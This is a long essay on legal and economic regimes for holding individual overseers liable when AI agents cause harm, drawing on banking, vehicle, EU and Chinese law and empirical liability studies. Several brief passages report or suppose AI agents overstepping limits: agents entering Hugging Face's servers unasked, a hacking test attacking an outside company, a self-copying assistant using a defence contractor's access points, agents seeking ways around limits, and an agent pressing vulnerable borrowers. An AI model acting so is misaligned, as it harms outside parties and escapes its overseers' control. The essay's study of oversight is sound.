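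TSB switched systems over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost immediately, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

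The PRA's case against Abarca was mainly about an April 5 letter in which SABIS told TSB it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the letter relied in part on assurances with caveats from SABIS's own suppliers. The PRA found that the suppliers' assurances were to some extent expressions of intention or expectation, not facts about completed work. Abarca told the bank's leadership, in a single paragraph, that TSB could rely on the letter, but he did not attach it, and the board never received it. He also did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically.

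TSB had already put a few services on the new platform, and each launch had run into problems, but Abarca did not have the bank formally reassess whether SABIS could cope with the rest. The PRA concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It fined him £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he settled early.

He breached a rule about his own conduct, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the regulations. The PRA did not require a perfect result from him, or claim that a chief information officer should have personally found the faults, which it traced to configuration, capacity and coding. It acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the migration from 2017, and that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the platform was ready.

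An executive who buys an AI agent from a supplier is in a similar position. The supplier writes that the agent has passed its safety tests, and the executive can't inspect the model. On the PRA's reasoning, the executive should still find out which tests the supplier has finished, ask what any caveats mean, report those caveats to the board, and check again if problems appear early.

The case is weaker as a deterrent. According to the Bank of England, the PRA and FCA jointly fined TSB £48.65 million, nearly 600 times what Abarca paid. His fine came five years after the failure. Because he settled, no tribunal reviewed the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

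### Applying the regime to AI

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) found that regulators were not doing enough about the risks. The committee recommended that the FCA explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need to defend themselves if AI causes harm, as Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises. The regulators replied in April, largely pointing to existing rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the FCA relied on a 2024 document about how those rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, apply to AI.

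The FCA commissioned the Mills Review to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Its final report, published on July 6, made seven recommendations, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). None was for a new AI rulebook. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes the finding that the overall framework "remains sound", but the firm adds "for now" and asks what will happen when no human is involved in each decision. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous systems.

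On October 19 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice with governance and accountability as one of three themes. A Latham & Watkins briefing, which appeared as LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), said firms had found it hard to apply the old rules to new situations and advised them to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Rundle argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

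A month later, the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds the system or buys it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

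A senior manager now knows that they are responsible, but not how much checking is enough. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to negotiate with customers who have fallen behind on their loans, and after an update the agent starts pressing vulnerable people to borrow more. The TSB case suggests that the manager should have asked for test results and reassessed the supplier after the update. It doesn't indicate how many trial conversations the bank should have run, or whether a person should have read a sample of the real ones every day.

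It may also be unclear which manager is responsible for the agent. The head of lending, the chief operating officer and the head of technology could each read their own statement and conclude that the agent is someone else's responsibility. The head of lending decides what the agent is for, so should not be able to escape responsibility by pointing to the head of technology. But a firm that wants to know in advance who is responsible would do better to make the agent one manager's responsibility in that manager's statement.

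Some agents won't be in anyone's statement because no manager knows about them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that directors ought to know of this risk anyway, because they are legally expected to inform themselves and maintain reporting systems. The same argument would probably apply to a senior manager. Reasonable steps might then include finding out what staff have installed.

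### Staff who approve trading algorithms

British financial regulation also requires named people below senior manager level for one kind of automated system, the trading algorithm. This is a program that decides details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. Under the FCA's certification rules, a firm must certify anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm or a significant change to one, and any staff responsible for monitoring whether an algorithm keeps to the rules.

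The employer, not the regulator, must certify the person every year, and must be satisfied that they are honest, competent and suitably trained. Rules Britain inherited from the European Union provide much of the necessary power by requiring firms to test algorithms before using them, employ enough people who understand them, monitor trading in real time, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once with a "kill" function.

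Certified staff must act with due skill, care and diligence, and the FCA can fine or ban those who don't. But the prominent cases about trading controls have ended in penalties for firms. Citigroup's London trading business paid the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority £61.6 million in 2024 after a trader's typing error led it to sell $1.4 billion of shares.

This is probably the closest existing model for the engineer who launches an agent. She would answer for a particular decision, made when she could ask questions and refuse, and would not have to follow thousands of actions as they happened. The model would also give her some protection against a manager in a hurry, who could not simply tell an uncertified colleague to approve the launch.

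The government plans to weaken the statutory basis of the scheme. In its consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), it said it would remove certification, including the annual renewal, from the Act and let the regulators design a lighter version. It would also repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities. The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". Several respondents had complained that the certificate had become a formality that gave firms no new information, while a small minority said that certification maintains a sense of personal accountability below the top level. The changes need an Act of Parliament.

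Both sides could be right about different jobs. An annual certificate adds little for a branch adviser whose work hardly changes. An algorithm can change overnight, so for the person who approves it, signing off each new version matters more than the yearly certificate.

### Driverless vehicles in Germany

Germany has permitted driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, if each has a "technical supervisor". The Road Traffic Act defines this as a natural person, so a company can't fill the role itself. The supervisor works remotely and can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

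If, for example, a fallen tree blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle stops safely, proposes a way round, and sends the supervisor enough information to judge the proposal. The supervisor must assess it promptly and decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers if it has stopped because of a problem. The supervisor is not expected to watch the road continuously and may oversee several vehicles.

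A 2022 regulation requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, a driving licence for the vehicle's class, and training on the system, and to be personally reliable.

German law is much more lenient towards the supervisor than towards a driver who causes a crash. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company operating it, is liable for injuries without proof of fault and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The supervisor is liable only for their own carelessness. If it kills someone, they could be prosecuted under the ordinary criminal code for negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. Few vehicles have operated under the law so far, so we can infer little from the absence of prominent prosecutions.

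The supervisor's job is feasible because the vehicle signals when it needs help. An overseer who has to find ten bad actions among 200,000 by AI agents gets no such signal. Developers can build agents that stop and ask before certain actions, but OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without asking anyone. A German-style duty would suit agents that reliably recognise when they have reached a limit, but agents that look for ways around their limits need an external barrier to stop them.

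### Driverless vehicles in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out when a person is not liable. It applies to cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey. While an authorised car is driving itself, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and gives them immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives, such as running a red light.

The immunity ends if the car issues a demand to take over and the time allowed for this passes. The user is then responsible for the driving again, so they must stay fit to drive and able to notice the demand. Even while immune, they remain responsible for matters other than the driving itself, such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts.

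Responsibility for the driving moves to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which must meet safety requirements and can face fines or lose its authorisation. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

Individuals at these companies can still be criminally liable, but for offences involving safety information. A company commits an offence if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information or withholds information it should have provided. The Act allows the government to require a company to nominate an individual responsible for this information. If the company commits the offence, that individual can be guilty too, unless they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Senior managers who consented to the offence or connived in it can also be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison,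 or 14 years for an aggravated offence involving death or serious injury.

A nominated individual can check whether a test report is complete, but nobody can guarantee that a car will never hit a pedestrian. The offence also protects the rest of the regulatory system, because regulators can't judge a car's safety from doctored evidence. A developer's head of safety could have the same duty for what the company tells the authorities about its agents. Abarca's case was a milder version of this problem, because people passed assurances upward without the caveats.

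The offence would not cover a company that truthfully reported a poor safety system and used it anyway. Regulators would have to stop that company through its licence. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet applied the offence or its defence to a nominated individual.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that those people can understand its limits, override it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

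Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that assigns an untrained intern as overseer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). The Act sets no penalty for the assigned overseer, although someone who runs a business in their own name could be fined as the business. An overseer who misses something therefore answers mainly to their employer and to whatever national law applies.

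These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, so there is no enforcement record yet. It is uncertain how well the duties suit agents. Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of oversight assume identifiable moments at which a person can step in. They think their proposal, in which the overseer sets the rules beforehand, is arguably in line with Article 14.

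China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which covers automated decisions about individuals among other things, penalizes people as well as companies. In serious cases, the managers directly in charge and other staff directly responsible for a violation face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (up to about $140,000) and a temporary ban from senior posts. The company faces a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

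The Chinese authorities have used such powers against top executives. In July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan for illegally collecting and handling data, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The case concerned data practices across the company rather than a faulty algorithm. Unlike a British bank, Didi did not have to agree with a regulator beforehand on what each executive was responsible for. Officials decide afterwards who was "directly responsible", so in another case they could just as well penalise an engineer.

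### Duties that a person can perform

| Regime | Named person | What the person must do | Heaviest personal penalty | Use against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Executive in charge of the activity | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Unlimited fine, ban | Rare; Abarca in 2023 |
| UK algorithm certification | Employee who approves or monitors trading algorithms | Use due skill, care and diligence | Unlimited fine, ban | No prominent case |
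| German Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | Answer the vehicle's requests and switch it off when it signals | Prison, under general criminal law | No prominent case |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Individual nominated for safety information | Take care that the information is true and complete | Prison | Not yet fully in force |
| EU AI Act | Overseer assigned by the organisation | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | None under the Act | Not yet in force for high-risk systems |
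| Chinese data law | Managers and staff directly responsible | Keep data handling lawful | Fine of 1 million yuan, ban | Didi's two top executives in 2022 |

Under each of these regimes, the named person has a specific duty, such as checking a supplier's claims or responding to a vehicle's request, but does not have to guarantee what the machine will do. A court or regulator does not need to explain why the machine behaved as it did to decide whether the person performed that duty. Liability without fault, where it exists, falls on whoever operates the system and can insure against it, such as the keeper of a German vehicle.

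Most of the regimes give the named person some power along with the duty. The German supervisor can deactivate the vehicle, and the EU overseer must have authority as well as training. The Senior Managers Regime is weaker here because it rests on the assumption that an executive has enough resources. It does not get a chief information officer the money for more testing if his board refuses to pay, though he can record the refusal, which would help to show that he took reasonable steps.

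The small number of cases is hard to interpret. Executives who fear for their careers may prevent the failures that would have led to a fine, and regulators can reject a weak candidate or press a firm to improve without opening a case. But regulators may instead have found the duty too difficult to enforce. Investigations take years, Pottage won, and Abarca's settlement left open what "reasonable steps" means for a complex computer system. Counting penalties isn't enough to tell whether the duty deters people or is just rarely enforced. That would require comparing how people behaved before and after they became personally liable.

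## Economic models of personal liability

A company that has to pay for the harm its AI agents cause already has a reason to make its staff careful, and it can do so by training them, checking their work and dismissing those who are careless. Economists therefore usually assume the company is liable and ask what the state gains by also punishing an employee.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that state penalties for employees are useful when an employer cannot punish them severely enough. An employer can dismiss a careless employee, but she may soon find another job, and it can sue her only for savings that are tiny compared with the harm. The state can collect more, because people who face jail for an unpaid fine will borrow from friends and relatives to pay it. It can also imprison her outright.

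In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, an accident costs $500,000. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if he takes precautions that cost him $2,000. The precautions prevent $15,000 of expected harm, so he should take them. But if the employer can only withhold his pay of about $32,000, they save him less than $1,000 in expected losses, so he doesn't take them. An additional fine of $100,000 makes the precautions worthwhile for him. The employer then has to pay him more to cover the precautions and the risk of the fine, but its total costs fall from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would also deduct the fine from the employer's liability, since the employer already pays for it through higher wages.

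Companies can also have too little at stake. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such a person takes too little care and is too willing to start a dangerous activity. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than it has. A start-up with a few million dollars in the bank that runs powerful AI agents is in the same position.

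### One overseer and a £50 million risk

Suppose a company wants to deploy an AI agent that is worth £2m a year to the public but has a 2% chance each year of causing £50m of harm. An overseer can reduce the chance to 1% by taking care that costs her £50,000 in time and effort. Her care prevents £500,000 of expected harm, so she should take it. Assume that everyone knows these figures, that she weighs each risk by its average cost, and that investigators always trace the harm to her.

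Suppose the most a named individual can pay is £1m, and spending £50,000 on care would cut her chance of being penalised from 2% to 1%. Care would lower her expected fine by only £10,000, from £20,000 to £10,000, so she doesn't take it. If she instead faced a prison term that she minded as much as losing £6m, the same care would be worth £60,000 to her, and she would take it. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) similarly treat prison as a second-best option for environmental damage when a person's assets limit what a fine can do.

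| Punishment if the harm occurs | Expected cost to her without care | Expected cost with care | What care saves her | Does she spend £50,000 on care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of £1m | £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | No |
| Prison, valued at £6m | £120,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 | Yes |
| The same prison term, but only if she was careless | £120,000 | £0 | £120,000 | Yes |

The threat of prison makes her careful if she takes the job, but it may also make her turn the job down. If the company offers her a £20,000 bonus for approving the deployment, she refuses because the bonus is less than the £50,000 cost of care plus the £60,000 cost of her remaining risk. The public loses a deployment that would have been worth £1.39m a year after subtracting the expected harm and all her costs.

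The company can solve this by paying her £110,000 or slightly more. She keeps the money whether or not anything goes wrong, so taking care still saves her £60,000. She still takes care, and the deployment goes ahead. Fear of prison is therefore most likely to block useful deployments when a company adds oversight to someone's existing job for a token bonus, or when the benefits go to the public and the company earns too little to pay someone to take the risk.

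Some companies could give their overseers enough reason to be careful without the threat of prison. This overseer would take care if she stood to lose anything worth more than £5m after an accident. If an executive holds £10m of shares that the company can cancel after an accident, taking care is already worth £100,000 to her. An engineer with modest savings doesn't have that much to lose. The economic case for prison is therefore strongest for the people with the least money, who often have the least power over budgets and deadlines. Polinsky and Shavell would reply that middle and lower managers may have more direct control over the decisions that lead to accidents.

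### Punishing only careless overseers

Polinsky and Shavell would hold the company liable for all the harm, however careful its staff were, but punish an employee only for carelessness. An overseer who can escape punishment by taking care has a much stronger reason to take it than one who can only reduce her risk of punishment. In the example, a prison term that she values at just over £2.5m would be enough to make her take care, half of what strict liability requires. The company would need to pay her only £50,000, for the care itself. If everyone responded as the model predicts, nobody would go to prison. The company would still pay for the harm, so its prices would reflect the damage its agents do.

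This supports Judge Gruender's view in the DeCoster case that an officer's punishment should rest on negligence. But a negligence rule works only if courts can recognise care. Suppose they wrongly convict a careful overseer after one accident in four. She then faces an expected punishment of £15,000 a year, and would spend up to that amount on paperwork that protects her in court, even if it does nothing for safety. Polinsky and Shavell warn that such errors can lead employees to take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. Such errors are likely because there is no settled standard for overseeing AI agents.

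### Paying someone to carry the risk

The named person may be unable to affect safety, because she has the title but cannot delay a launch or stop an agent. Under strict liability she faces a 2% chance of prison whatever she does, so the company can pay her £120,000 to accept that risk. The expected harm stays at £1m a year. Similarly, some German newspapers once employed a "sitting editor" to serve the real editor's prison sentences.

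A real overseer costs £110,000, which is £10,000 less than a figurehead, but sometimes delays a launch. A company that pays nothing for the harm will prefer the figurehead once those delays cost it more than £10,000 a year. If the company must pay the full £50m, a real overseer's care also saves it £500,000 a year in expected damages, so it will accept delays costing up to £510,000. If it has only £5m to lose, the limit is £60,000. Holding the company liable is therefore an important protection against scapegoating, but it works badly for companies that cannot pay.

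A company could also look for an overseer who is less afraid of prison. Someone who thinks the prison term is only as bad as losing £3m would not take care, because taking care would save her just £30,000, and she would accept the job for £60,000. If the company pays nothing for the harm, she is the cheapest candidate.

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) discusses people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor benefit most from it, such as an accountant whose client is committing fraud. Such people can prevent it mainly by refusing to cooperate. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) adds that punishing them works only if wrongdoers can't easily find a more obliging gatekeeper. An overseer who must approve each AI deployment is a gatekeeper whom her employer can replace. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes such replacements harder, at least for top posts,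 because a regulator has to approve the new person.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of companies and individual wrongdoers deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. For AI agents, one would have to show that threatening the overseer with liability achieves something that making the developer pay more would not.

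### Indemnities and insurance

Many companies indemnify their managers against fines as well as damages, where the law allows it, and buy insurance for the same purpose. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) cites a survey in which 98% of American companies with more than 500 shareholders had insurance for directors and officers.

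An indemnity changes little for the overseer with £1m, because the fine was too small to make her careful anyway. It matters more for an executive with £8m. An £8m fine would make care worth £80,000 to her, so she would be careful, but if the company promises to pay the fine, being careful saves her no money.

A company that pays for the harm has its own reasons to be cautious about indemnities, which weakens this case for banning them. It does better to leave the executive exposed to the fine unless it can tell whether she is careful, in which case it can refuse to cover her when she is careless. Polinsky and Shavell would allow indemnities and insurance as long as the company's and the employee's liabilities add up to the harm, because the parties then have reason to weigh the security that coverage gives against the resulting loss of care.

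Mullin and Snyder examine a worse case, in which a company's owners profit from a crime and an employee commits it only because the company rewards her. They find that banning indemnities is usually inefficient even then, because courts sometimes punish innocent people, and indemnities let honest companies take on that risk for employees who are less able to bear it. A ban makes employee fines more burdensome for all companies, but proportionally more so for honest ones. They make an exception where prosecutors need the employee to testify against the company. Prosecutors can offer her a smaller fine in return, but she gains nothing from the offer if the company would have paid the fine anyway. After an incident with AI agents, the witness might be an engineer who knows which warnings reached the executives.

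The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can check how careful an executive is. To cover an £8m fine at cost, an insurer would charge £80,000 a year for a careful executive and £160,000 for a careless one. If it can check, she saves £80,000 by spending £50,000 on care, so insurance keeps her careful. If it can't, her premium doesn't depend on her care, and she has no reason to take any. Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to verify safety devices than behaviour. An insurer could probably confirm that a test has no internet access, but would struggle to judge how carefully someone reads alerts.

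The overseer with £1m is unlikely to insure against a civil claim for the whole £50m. Cover would cost £500,000 a year even if she were careful, and 98% of that would go towards damages beyond her £1m. Legislators can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve decisions about risky activities, but may also keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

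Prison still deters an overseer when her employer or insurer would pay a fine, because nobody can serve the sentence for her. The company can still compensate her with money. A higher salary paid in advance leaves her with a reason to avoid prison, but a promise of £6m if a court convicts her would remove that reason, because she would be equally well off either way. A law that relies on prison should therefore allow extra pay for the risk but forbid payments that depend on conviction.

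American state laws forbid companies from indemnifying officers for wilful crimes, but Mullin and Snyder note that some federal crimes require little or no proof of intent, and a conviction for one of them does not by itself imply bad faith. An officer convicted of an offence like Park's might therefore still have the company pay the fine.

### When looking for trouble costs more than ignoring it

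In the example so far, investigators always trace the harm to the overseer. In practice they may depend on records that she and her company keep. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows why a company might then prefer not to monitor its employees. In the paper's example, employees commit five offences without monitoring, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each, so the company expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, employees commit three offences, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half penalties, plus the cost of monitoring. It is therefore better off not monitoring, and a larger penalty increases the difference.

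The same reasoning applies to an overseer who discovers that her agents have broken into another company. Suppose investigators would have a one-in-five chance of tracing the break-in to her if she kept quiet, and would be certain to if she reported it. If she would pay £6m to avoid the prison term, keeping quiet has an expected cost of £1.2m and reporting costs the full £6m. She therefore keeps quiet, and the other company doesn't learn that it needs to repair its systems.

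A lighter sentence for prompt reporting could persuade the overseer to report, if she minded it less than losing £1.2m. It wouldn't necessarily make her much less careful beforehand, because an overseer who expects to keep quiet faces only a one-in-five chance of the full term. Arlen and Kraakman draw on similar work by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell on why the law should induce wrongdoers to report themselves. But with or without the lighter sentence, care is worth only about £12,000 to her. She would spend £50,000 on care to avoid the £6m prison term only if investigators traced at least five in six incidents. Logs that she can't switch off or delete would probably improve safety more than a longer sentence.

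Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high penalty for companies, reduced if the company monitors, investigates and reports properly. The reduced penalty should still make the company pay for the harm, so that it has a reason to prevent it. They think strict liability works well for prevention, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, because the company knows best which measures suit it. They prefer a legal duty for monitoring and reporting, because a company that performs this duty should not be worse off for what it finds. They expect even a poorly specified duty to produce some monitoring. Hamdani and Klement likewise conclude that very harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring within it.

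*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses a more generous bargain for AI companies, in which they receive immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Haykel argues that companies will be more open if openness can't be used against them. That is plausible, but a company with full immunity would no longer pay for the harm its agents did. Arlen and Kraakman's approach seems better because it rewards disclosure while still making companies pay for harm. Haykel also considers a no-fault compensation scheme, which would pay victims quickly but would not by itself make anyone more careful.

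### Tracing the harm and fining the agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why tracing harms to a person may become harder. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant copies itself and works with other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's access points, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every AI action to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. This would raise the chance of holding someone liable, though that person might know as little as the user in the story.

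They also argue that human liability will not be enough, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. They propose "algorithmic corporations", owned by humans but run by AI systems. Such a corporation could hold money and computing power, and could lose them in court. AI systems that needed those resources for their goals would have a reason to obey the law. The human owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

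The proposal assumes that agents will respond to losing resources much as a rational company would. Shavell's problem would also apply, because an algorithmic corporation with £200,000 would treat a £50m liability as a £200,000 one unless the law required it to hold more assets or buy insurance.

### The assumptions that AI strains

The model's least realistic assumption for AI agents is that the probabilities are known. If the actual yearly risk with care is above 3.9%, the deployment in the example does more harm than good, and the overseer is right to refuse it. If she believes that the risks with and without care are both a tenth of the figures given, taking care is worth only £6,000 to her, so she doesn't take it. If she believes they are ten times the figures given, she will demand £650,000 to take the job. The same prison term can therefore lead her to be careless or to refuse the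 job, depending on her guess about the risks. Before July 2026, an engineer might honestly have thought there was almost no chance that a hacking test would attack an outside company.

How much care reduces the risk is also uncertain. If the overseer's best efforts reduce it only from 2% to 1.8%, they still prevent £100,000 of expected harm and are worthwhile for the public. But they reduce her own expected loss by only £12,000, so even the threat of prison doesn't persuade her to make them. In that case, research into better safeguards would help more than a harsher penalty, because it would give her more effective ways to reduce the risk.

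The assumption that overseers are rational is doubtful in any industry. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely severe one, even when the expected penalty is the same. A prison sentence with a 1% or 2% yearly chance is both very unlikely and very severe. Regulators might get more care from modest, frequent fines for visible lapses, such as running a test with its monitor switched off, even if the agents did no harm.

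## Studies of people whose personal exposure changed

It is hard to tell whether personal liability makes people careful, because careful and careless people may choose different jobs. The best evidence comes from laws that changed some people's personal exposure but not that of similar people.

### Bankers who married at different times

In New England after the American Civil War, a banker's exposure to his bank's failure depended partly on when he had married. If a national bank failed, its shareholders, including its managers, lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' face value. Under common law, a husband took ownership of most of his wife's movable property, so his creditors could seize it. State legislatures then passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. A banker who married after such a law could keep his wife's wealth out of creditors' reach if the bank collapsed,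 but a colleague who had married earlier could lose it.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) used this difference to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law had more debt relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

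Wedding dates are not random, and men who married after a law were probably younger on average. Young managers might take more risks anyway, but the effects were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which youth alone would not explain. The study therefore supports Shavell's argument that people with less to lose take too little care.

These managers chose how much risk their banks took, rather than monitoring risks that others had chosen. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence about executives who decide to deploy AI agents than about employees who read the alerts.

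### Nevada's protection for directors and officers

In 2001 Nevada changed its law so that, by default, directors and officers would no longer be personally liable for breaches of their duties to the company, including careless ones, unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (2021) explains that the change applied to every company incorporated in Nevada and needed no shareholder vote.

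Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after the change in Nevada law. The Nevada companies fell in value, especially those whose investors had little other protection, and their operating performance got worse. They also had to correct errors in their published accounts more often. This last result is the most relevant to overseers, since one would expect more honest mistakes from managers who checked less carefully.

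Donelson and Yust found that chief executives' pay became less sensitive to performance after the legal threat weakened, so boards did not compensate by tying pay more closely to results.

In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, Eldar (2017) disputes Donelson and Yust's study. Nevada had already allowed companies to exempt their managers from liability through their charters, and about two thirds of the Nevada companies in Eldar's sample had done so before 2001, so the new law changed little for them. Eldar also objects that Donelson and Yust's final sample had only 132 firms, because they left out companies that had moved into or out of Nevada. When Eldar repeated the analysis with 204 firms, the fall in value was small and not statistically significant. A separate test on the share prices of 106 Nevada companies found no drop when the law passed.

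If most managers were already exempt, either the law had a very large effect on the rest, enough to show up in the average, or something else caused the decline. Eldar's new tests cover company value and don't explain the accounting errors, but the objection about charters applies to those errors too. Eldar accepts earlier evidence that Nevada companies correct their accounts unusually often, and suggests that fragile companies may choose Nevada because they can't afford lawsuits. The Nevada evidence is therefore much weaker than the evidence on bankers.

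Both sides of this dispute also measure harm mainly by what shareholders lose. A law could leave shareholders no worse off while making managers more careless about strangers, who are the likely victims of an AI agent.

### Audit partners and their colleagues' mistakes

An audit partner leads the team of accountants that checks a company's published accounts. Until 2001, partners in British audit firms could lose their homes and savings over a colleague's negligence. Britain then allowed the firms to become limited liability partnerships. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, give the example of a firm with $50 million that faces a $150 million claim. Under the old rules, the partners together could lose up to $100 million of their private wealth as well as the firm's money. In a limited liability partnership, only the negligent partner's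 private wealth is at risk.

In theory, switching to limited liability could make audits better or worse. Each partner has more reason to be careful with her own audits, because she would bear more of the loss, but less reason to check her colleagues' work. Lennox and Li compared the 38 firms in their sample that switched with firms that kept unlimited liability. They used three measures of quality, including how often auditors qualified their opinions, and found no significant overall change. Clients didn't leave or demand lower fees either.

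But the firms that switched took on a riskier mix of clients, with more publicly traded companies. Partners seem to have done each audit about as well as before but become more willing to accept risky clients. A developer that protected its executives from liability for each other's decisions might likewise run each test as carefully as before but agree to riskier tests.

The firms chose whether to switch, and larger firms with riskier clients were more likely to do so, which makes the comparison less reliable. Partners also remained liable for their own negligence. Lennox and Li cite a study of China which found that auditors in companies that shielded them even from liability for negligence were less likely to qualify their opinions than auditors in partnerships with unlimited liability. Removing auditors' liability for their own work may do more damage than removing their liability for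 a colleague's.

### Signing a report and appearing on a form

British audit partners used to sign reports in the firm's name, until a new rule required them to sign in their own. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audits improved afterwards. According to the summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, abnormal accruals fell significantly. Accruals are entries for money that a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid. They depend partly on managers' estimates, so unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are making the results look better than they are. Fewer companies also reached an earnings target, which suggests that auditors were resisting adjustments that would have helped companies reach it.

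Audit fees rose significantly too. Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results generally supported the conclusion that audit quality had improved.

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, introduced a milder rule in January 2017. Partners still sign only the firm's name, but the firm names the partner on a separate form, which goes on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing. Steven Harris, then a member of the board, had wanted partners to sign their own names and accepted the form as a compromise.

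Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the first months of the American rule. Several measures of audit quality improved compared with the same companies' audits a year earlier. The researchers then compared the affected companies with two groups that the rule should not have affected, companies that had already disclosed their partners' names at shareholder meetings and companies that had received their audit reports just before the rule took effect. In these comparisons, eight of nine measures showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was that companies became quicker to report bad news in their earnings. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not measurably relative to the other group.

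The study's results do not rule out small benefits. For the eight measures, the plausible effects ranged up to about a third of a standard deviation, which describes how much companies typically differ.

### Why the British and American results differ

The two studies share an author, Chan Li, so the researchers' attitudes to regulation are unlikely to explain the different results. One difference between the countries is that a British partner signs the opinion in her own name when she gives it, which may make her reconsider a doubtful figure, whereas an American partner's name appears later, on a form that few people read.

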